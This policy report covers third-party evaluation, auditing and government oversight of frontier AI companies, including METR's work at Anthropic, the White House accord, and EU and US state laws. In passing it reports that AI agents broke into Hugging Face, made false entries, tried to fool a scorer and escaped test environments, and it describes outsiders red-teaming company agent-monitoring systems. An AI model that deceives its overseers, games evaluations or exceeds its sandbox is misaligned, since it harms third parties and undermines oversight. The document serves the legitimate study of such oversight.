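Outsiders need a company's permission to examine its unreleased frontier models. Brundage and colleagues write that companies usually grant this through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Companies can also heavily influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and how much of it others can read.

### From invitation to publication

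In September, METR (2026) described a fairly ordinary pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Under an unpaid agreement, METR assessed how well the model could do AI research. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one staff member available for an interview. METR also had access to the model and its visible reasoning for 10 business days, and ran a few tests of its own. It then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR approved the final text, and Anthropic published it in the model's safety documentation.

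METR called this assessment preliminary, and most of the evidence came from Anthropic. An evaluator with ten days has enough time to notice that a model is much stronger than its developer claims, but not enough to repeat 212 benchmarks.

How much an evaluator can discover depends on what the company opens up.

| Access to | What an evaluator can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | How the product behaves for customers | Anything the company uses only internally |
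| An unreleased model | What the next product can do, while the company can still delay it | How the company trained it, and how it behaved in training |
| Internal data | How fast models are improving, and what has gone wrong | Whatever the company doesn't record or hand over |
| Staff | Why the company made its decisions | What staff don't know or won't mention |

Some of METR's other work involved deeper access to the companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that they would lose control of AI agents working inside them. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking a company's system for monitoring its own agents, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. They found new vulnerabilities both times. Companies have good reason to welcome such findings, because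 they can fix the flaws.

It is less clear what happens when an evaluator finds that a company has reasoned badly. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the sample, the questions and the way Anthropic framed them made the answers nearly worthless as evidence about overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the research itself. METR's freedom to publish this is very valuable, but Anthropic had no obligation to withdraw the report, limit its models or even reply.

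Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour just by finding faults. Somebody must also require the company to fix the faults, and the bad news must reach people outside the company.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, although it uses a lot of free computing credit from AI companies. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. One of its donors is the UK AI Security Institute, so the two evaluators are not entirely independent of each other.

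The institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government. It continues to test the world's most capable models before their release, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a Foreign Office minister's written answer of 3 December. It has worked by agreement with the companies, as METR does, though a company may find it more awkward to refuse a government. The institute can also draw on official knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a charity would struggle to get. The United States also has a government testing centre.

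| | METR | UK AI Security Institute | Commercial auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | By agreement; has included unreleased models, internal data and staff | By agreement; includes models before release | Whatever the contract allows |
| Funding | Donations, some public money and free model use | British taxpayers | Usually fees from the company under review |
| Publication | Its own conclusions, after the company's redactions | Its own decision, within its agreements | Usually only with the client's consent |

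Commercial firms have only recently entered this work. Anthropic has named as evaluators Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude, under a partnership with Anthropic announced in December 2025. Accenture therefore has more to lose from a harsh finding than a nonprofit that takes no company money. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate.

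### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best-documented case of an outsider examining a frontier company's internal data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training measurements, and figures on computing, headcount and AI use. Researchers explained the data. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

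The dates when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees were among the most useful information METR received. Some of those models were never released to the public, so someone who tracks only product launches would miss them, even though Anthropic was already using them to help build their successors. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models or receive access to them. It therefore had less direct contact with the models than in the Mythos evaluation, though it knew more about Anthropic.

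METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but its agreement with Anthropic let the company remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended significantly on it. METR freely published its main conclusions, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

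In its spring report on four companies, by contrast, METR said that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Companies are apparently much more willing to let an outsider publish evidence about misbehaving agents than about the pace of their own research.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions has merit. A competitor that learned how Anthropic had sped up its research could speed up too, and people worried about the race should not want that. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, which is when a second opinion is most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who was by then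 its responsible scaling officer, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions and request the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to supply the report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December.

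Byrne argues that a good reason not to publish something isn't necessarily a good reason to keep it from a committee that promises not to publish it. That seems right, though each additional reader creates some risk. METR, for example, had two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

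### Just under two

The most revealing disagreement between METR and Anthropic was over Anthropic's statement, in the public version of its August risk report, that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The figure matters because one of Anthropic's own safety thresholds is set at a doubling.

METR had also read the private version of that report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote there that its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

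The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the figures could not show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. The public report's wording made the matter sound settled, and someone who had read only that report could not have known otherwise. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, so the dispute was only about whether a warning should already have been triggered.

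Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced that decision, but it had no power to force an earlier one.

### Evaluators at a desk in the company

Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models.

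By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. It was also in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. At the end of November, Amodei confirmed that work with embedded evaluators had begun and proposed requiring them by law.

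OpenAI had made the same commitment and already had its four-month pilot with Apollo Research. It also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators. A law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so supporting one puts it at less of a disadvantage than acting alone.

Embedded evaluators mainly have the advantage of learning about problems sooner. An evaluator working among OpenAI's engineers in May 2026 might have heard about the agents' message board weeks before the company's leaders understood it, and could have asked difficult questions and written a report. But an embedded evaluator at either company still cannot halt a training run, stop staff from using a model, block a release or make the company repair a fault.

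Evaluators who work in a company's office for months may also start to think like the company's staff. Anthropic's evaluators depend on it for equipment and building access, and a company could quietly favor friendlier evaluators when deciding whose arrangement to renew.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of four commitments without dates. On 3 December, after the companies had met the government's AI task force, the White House published deadlines, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out.

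| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to keep watch on how safe its models are |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and review compliance |

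All of this is voluntary, but it improves on the situation in September because a journalist can now call each company on 1 January and ask for the auditor's name.

Auditors check companies against standards that the companies write themselves and don't have to adopt until a month after hiring the auditors. The audits also have no deadline. If one started on 31 December and took 11 weeks, as METR's did at Anthropic, it would finish on 18 March, almost seven weeks after the board committee was supposed to meet. The directors at that meeting would have little more than the company's own account of its compliance to review.

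The list of deadlines doesn't specify how much an auditor may see, whether anyone will publish the results, or what happens if they are bad. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", so a company might satisfy it with an evaluator it already uses. The companies have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. An independent committee would also be a weaker check at Meta and SpaceX, where one person controls the votes that elect the directors.

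### How sure an audit can be

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors examine a whole company, including its internal use of models, information security and decision-making. Auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would judge the company against its own policies, the law and the best work elsewhere in the industry.

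Because no audit is certain, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. They consider this the peak of current practice and a suitable starting point for frontier AI in general. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's claims and considers risk across the organisation. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

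METR's autumn assessment had some features of level 2, such as internal data and interviews across the company, but it covered only one question and could not have ruled out deception. METR said the practices used in its 2025 review of an Anthropic report would not have held up against a developer trying to game them. For now, outside evaluation works much better on a company that wants to know the truth than on one that is hiding something, although the company hiding something needs it most.

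Brundage and colleagues also propose that each audit finding list the assumptions behind it and lapse if one of them fails. Under this rule, an auditor's approval of OpenAI's September training run would have lapsed as soon as an agent reached the internet.

### Enron's auditor

The usual objection to auditing is that the company pays the auditor. Enron, an energy company, hid large debts in partnerships that it kept off its books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world and approved the accounts year after year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work.

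In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron because of its risky accounting. They noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept the client. Carl Bass, one of the firm's own accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took Bass off the account. Enron went bankrupt that December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed documents, and by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, little of the firm remained.

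The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to put its reputation ahead of keeping Enron happy. But the Houston partners who made the decisions depended heavily on Enron. Concern for a firm's reputation restrains an auditor only if the person signing off on the accounts would lose more from a scandal than from upsetting the client.

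METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing company money, but it still needs the company's permission to come back, and without access it would soon have nothing to report to its donors. METR's review of Anthropic in May was critical, and Anthropic gave it much deeper access in August, which is some evidence that this dependence hasn't made METR timid. But Anthropic had been campaigning for outside evaluation and would have looked foolish shutting out a critic. The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord will probably be more like Andersen, because the company picks them and presumably pays them.

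### Too few people and no agreed tests

METR's website lists 27 technical staff. Putting a team of six inside each of the six companies that signed the accord would take 36 people. METR is not the only evaluator, but evaluators and frontier companies recruit from the same small group of experts, and the companies can pay far more. As a safeguard, Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between a company and an auditor, but this would make the shortage worse at first.

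AI auditors also lack agreed tests, whereas accountants have rules about what counts as revenue. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis, and METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Two honest auditors could therefore have disagreed about whether progress had doubled, and a company that chose its auditor would, in effect, also be choosing the method. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly says in EconoTimes that access needs to come with expertise and repeatable tests.

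METR says in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it has not meant to claim that it has audited anything or is providing meaningful oversight.

### Pooled money, licences, rotation and a right to publish

The most direct way to avoid the conflict of interest in Enron's audits is to stop companies from paying their auditors directly. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, which would choose the auditor and set the fee. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would raise $17 million, or $68 million a year at that rate. That one company's contribution would be close to what METR raised in its best-funded six months.

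An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for this idea. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The repeat measurements probably mattered as much as the change in how auditors were paid. AI evaluators have few tests they could repeat as confidently as anybody with the right instrument can remeasure a chimney's emissions.

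Licensing auditors would make it possible to punish bad ones. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal and which is funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers. The board's record is mixed. In about 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, although the board deliberately inspects riskier audits. Licensing auditors too early could also lock in weak tests and protect the few organisations that already have a licence.

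American law requires the partner in charge of an audit to leave the account after five years. Anthropic has existed for about that long, so auditors of AI companies would have to rotate much faster, and each new team would spend its first weeks learning how the company works. Replacing half the team at a time would help.

METR already has a partial right to publish, since it can tell readers when a redaction matters. That right would be stronger if someone other than the company ruled on disputed redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full text to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a shorter version. Anthropic could then keep its research methods from competitors, and Byrne's committee could ask a regulator who had read the full report whether the omitted material supported METR's conclusions.

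## What governments can demand, inspect and stop

Anthropic refused to show a British parliamentary committee the evidence it had removed from METR's report. A regulator with legal powers over AI could demand that evidence. In December 2026, most of the governments that matter for frontier AI could at most require a company to hand over documents. Only the European Union and China had laws that let officials order a model off the market, and none of the authorities described below had an express power to halt a training run.

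The table shows what each authority can do under laws written for AI. The United States has no such federal law, so its row shows the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

| Authority | Demand information | Inspect a model | Stop training | Stop release | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Not expressly | Yes, and recall a released model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
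| US federal government | Yes, in a consumer protection inquiry | Only by agreement | No | No | Mostly for breaking an earlier order or rule |
| California | Set documents and incident reports | No | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | Set documents and incident reports | No | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois | Set documents and incident reports | No | No | No | Yes |
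| United Kingdom | No | Only by agreement | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Not expressly | Yes | Under other laws |

A government with a "no" in the table can sometimes still act against AI companies indirectly, through older laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. Britain's Information Commissioner could make a similar order. In the United States, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, that made developers report the training of very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. To use one of these laws against a dangerous training run, officials would have to show that the problem fell within the law's subject, such as personal data or national defence.

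### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

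The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. If officials there suspect, for example, that a company has underestimated how well its model can attack computer networks, they can demand documents under Article 91. If the documents don't settle the matter, they can evaluate the model under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do it, with access through its programming interface or source code. If they find a serious and substantiated risk, they can tell the company under Article 93 to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that ignores one of these measures, which the Act calls requests.

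These steps are the closest AI law comes to bank supervision, although the Commission does not station examiners inside the companies. A fine of 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $392 million for OpenAI. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. An order to leave the European market would probably cost a frontier company far more than either fine.

### California's law and the incident it missed

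California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large AI developers to write their own safety frameworks, publish them and follow them. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must review their frameworks every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

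The law lists ten topics that a framework has to address, but each company sets its own thresholds for unacceptable risk.

Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Whistleblowers have a fairly strong position in court because they have to show only that a protected report contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them even without the report.

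Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that critics had wanted stronger safeguards.

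The change to incident reporting mattered within months, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In the state's view, the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack to it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

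Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had explained the difficulty in July. The law defines four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires all of the following:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
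- It did so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.
- Its behaviour showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's findings about false entries and attempts to fool a scorer, published 16 days after Snow spoke, make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. People can still dispute whether the attack showed an increased risk of catastrophe, but Arnold and Llerena object that a company shouldn't have to settle such questions before reporting an incident, since reports are meant to help officials settle them. Even a full report would have given the state little information, because the law requires only the date, a "short and plain statement", the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

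State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener is probably right that officials would have learned more, but the bill may not have prevented the attack. OpenAI could already shut its agents down once staff decided to, and an annual audit could easily have missed a problem that grew in about two months from a note on a message board to a break-in.

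Officials also struggle to tell whether companies obey the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, had predicted this problem, arguing that the state would have to depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

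The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November after the law's first year, is more favourable. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" under which government bodies trust companies to design their own safeguards but verify their claims. It also recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, increase the number of people who can evaluate models, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. However, SB 53 provides limited means of verifying companies' claims. It lets the attorney general sue a company for a false statement about catastrophic risk, but gives no official a right to test a model or see the data behind a company's summary.

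California has begun to respond. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the attack, and OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, asked for a tougher SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) describes two newer state laws on auditing. One creates state-approved auditors whom companies may choose to hire, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom also ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory verification, embedded auditors and kill switches.

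New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of California's approach, including its definition of a critical incident. They add two states that receive reports, but they don't widen the set of events that companies have to report. The RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, and makes them register with the state. It also places a new oversight office in the department that supervises New York's banks, but the office can't halt a company's business as a bank supervisor can. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that rule.

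### Models that stay inside the company

Product regulation usually starts when a company sells a product, and by then the company may have used a frontier model in its own research for months. Under China's generative AI rules, in force since 2023, for example, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers certain services to the Chinese public, and officials can inspect and suspend those services. The rules don't apply to an organisation that develops and uses a model without offering it to the public.

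European and American laws go somewhat further. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models. They must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses. In the EU, developers who have signed the Commission's code of practice must keep a safety framework and report serious incidents throughout a model's life.

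*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* looks at how much such rules would reveal. California's law requires companies to review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but doesn't define the word. The EU's code requires a detailed report on a model when the company puts it on the market, but officials mostly get a more general framework document for internal models. The code also calls for a new assessment after a material change, but leaves the developer to judge what is material, which is difficult when engineers keep retraining the model and connecting it to new tools.

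Fixed reporting dates are also a problem. If a company finishes a new model every 8 weeks, staff could start using one and replace it with its successor between two quarterly summaries. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only the risk assessments it carries out, and the law sets no minimum, it also has some incentive to do fewer or weaker ones.

Outsiders learn about a released product from customers' complaints and from tests by journalists and rivals, but they can't see a model that only employees use. Unless the company tells them, officials don't know which internal models exist, what those models can do or what staff have let them do, so they hardly know what to ask. The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plant, and with medicine, where companies submit their plans for a drug trial before it begins. The dates on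 which staff received new models were among the most useful facts that METR obtained at Anthropic, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to report such dates.

### The inquiries in Brussels and Washington

The Commission began to use its new powers in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

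On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any organisation based in the EU.

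Whether the AI Act covers the incidents is disputed, because they happened during tests and the Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* treats this exemption as narrow, and it would be hard to apply to a model that also writes a company's commercial software. Article 2(8) is a bigger problem for the Commission, because it exempts any research, testing or development activity before a model goes on the market or into service. That seems to include a cybersecurity test of an unreleased model.

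Article 2(8) doesn't protect "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that this describes agents breaking into a real company's computers. The companies could answer that they meant the tests to stay in a closed environment. The two models behind the Hugging Face attack may also need separate treatment. One was an unreleased research model and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already put Sol on the European market by July, the exemption for testing before release would no longer cover it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

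Timing is also a problem, because the incidents all took place before the Commission gained the power to fine companies on 2 August, although the companies already had duties under the Act. A charge that a company's risk assessment is still inadequate would avoid this problem, and would also be more useful because it would establish what a company has to do about tests from now on. If the companies win on the exemption, the Commission will be able to withdraw a dangerous product but will have little say over testing, where the worst incidents so far have happened.

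The US FTC has no AI law to interpret, but it confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies.

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A company that told customers its agents couldn't reach the internet, when it knew they could, might have deceived them. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Unfairness is harder to show for the 2026 incidents, because the main victims were other technology companies and the damage was modest.

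The FTC's subpoenas give it more power to obtain information than California has under SB 53. The FTC can also act against the models themselves. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage app company, delete facial recognition models built from customers' pictures. But that settlement concerned misused photographs and came well after the company had built the models. Consumer protection law lets the FTC investigate whether a company told the truth about its safeguards, but it gives officials little basis for deciding that a training run is too dangerous to continue.

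### Who would use the powers

Legal powers are of little use to an agency that can't understand the information it receives. The main technical body in the US government is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. METR raised seven times CAISSI's annual budget in six months.

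Besides its money problems, CAISSI has had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been acting director since. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a more formal arrangement in which three senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to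 help manage the centre.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Both could happen. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a result, but the centre no longer publishes results, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if the White House did. By contrast, American government engineers crash-test cars and publish the data, so anyone can challenge a safety rating that looks political.

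The FTC isn't well protected from the president either. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and the remaining members are Republicans.

In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By early November the White House said that Trump had formally established it. The president created this task force without an act of Congress, so it has no legal authority of its own to inspect a model, fine a company or stop a release. It can coordinate the agencies that do have powers and bargain with companies, as it did before the White House published deadlines for the voluntary accord on auditing. Companies that want government contracts have good reason to listen. Because the task force makes its requests informally, companies have no settled procedure for contesting them.

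Europe's AI Office is larger, with about 125 staff in 2025, who also work on promoting AI and on the Act's other rules. The Act gives it some independent help from a panel of outside scientists, who can formally alert the Commission to a risk. Such an alert is a ground for evaluating a model. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on recent incidents and on the automation of AI research. Officials there are evidently following the right subjects, though they can't yet compel much information about them.

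California sends companies' reports to an emergency agency known mainly for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. It has started to recruit specialists, including a contributor to *Trust but Verify*. Another contributor has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### The case for restraint

Many people who know these weaknesses don't want governments to have stronger powers, or don't want them yet. Some think the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. For that reason, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start.

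SB 53's first year partly supports this. In 2025 the legislature had to guess what a critical incident would look like, and it guessed wrong. But the mistake was to write a narrow definition into the statute, where only the legislature can change it. A law that required companies to report unexpected and dangerous behaviour, and let an agency revise the details, would have worked better. Arnold and Llerena recommend a similar approach. Starting in January 2027, California does require annual advice on updating the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical incident.

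There is no sign that the existing laws have caused the loss of ground to China that others worry about. The EU's duties have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, and over roughly that period METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic also raised a record sum from investors. This is weak evidence about tougher laws, however, because publishing a framework burdens a company far less than halting a training run. Chinese companies are also regulated, since their government already requires approval steps before many AI services reach the public.

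The complaint about conflicting state laws has less support so far, at least for frontier safety. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident, and a company can meet both the 15-day and the 72-hour deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The complaint is more reasonable as a forecast, because dozens of other states could pass their own versions. In December, California legislators introduced further bills on independent oversight and recursive self-improvement.

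The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws dates to at least 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Moses lists California's laws among the targets. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that nobody had formally introduced. It would create a federal framework and override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

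There is a reasonable case for federal rules. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger reporting, accept that states often lack the expertise and legitimacy to deal with threats to national security. SB 53 already allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard for reporting incidents. It also overrides AI safety rules made by California's cities, for much the same reason that companies want Congress to override California. The key question is whether a federal law would replace the state rules with something at least as strong. If it didn't, a company that finished a model every 8 weeks would build about 19 before the states could act again.

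The most serious of these objections is the risk of political abuse, and there is evidence for it. China also uses its power over the release of AI services for censorship, by requiring generated content to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose. If officials had also had the power to block models, they could have threatened the company's whole business.

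The US has not needed protections against this because its laws contain no power to stop a release. In the EU, the Commission must let a company respond before it decides on a fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the penalty. These protections should make a purely political fine difficult, though they also give a company time to delay a justified one. They have not been tested in an emergency, since the Commission had not ordered any general-purpose model off the market by early December 2026. Anyone who proposes an American equivalent will also have to decide who runs it, and CAISI's recent history is a good reason not to choose the White House.

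## Institutions that could close the gap

Most proposals for stronger outside oversight of AI companies borrow designs from industries that already have it, such as aviation, banking and nuclear power. Each of these designs has failed badly at least once. Readers can compare the proposals by asking who would see what a company is doing, who could stop it, who would pay, how fast the overseer could act, and what would happen to a company that refused to comply.

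### Approval before release, as in aviation

An airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design. In June 2026 Amodei proposed similar rules for AI. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. Companies would also have to protect their models' weights and promptly report incidents in these four areas.

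Refusal would cost a company money under this design, because it could not sell its system without approval. But the proposal dealt with deployment, so it would have given officials no say over the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei thought stricter rules might become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes.

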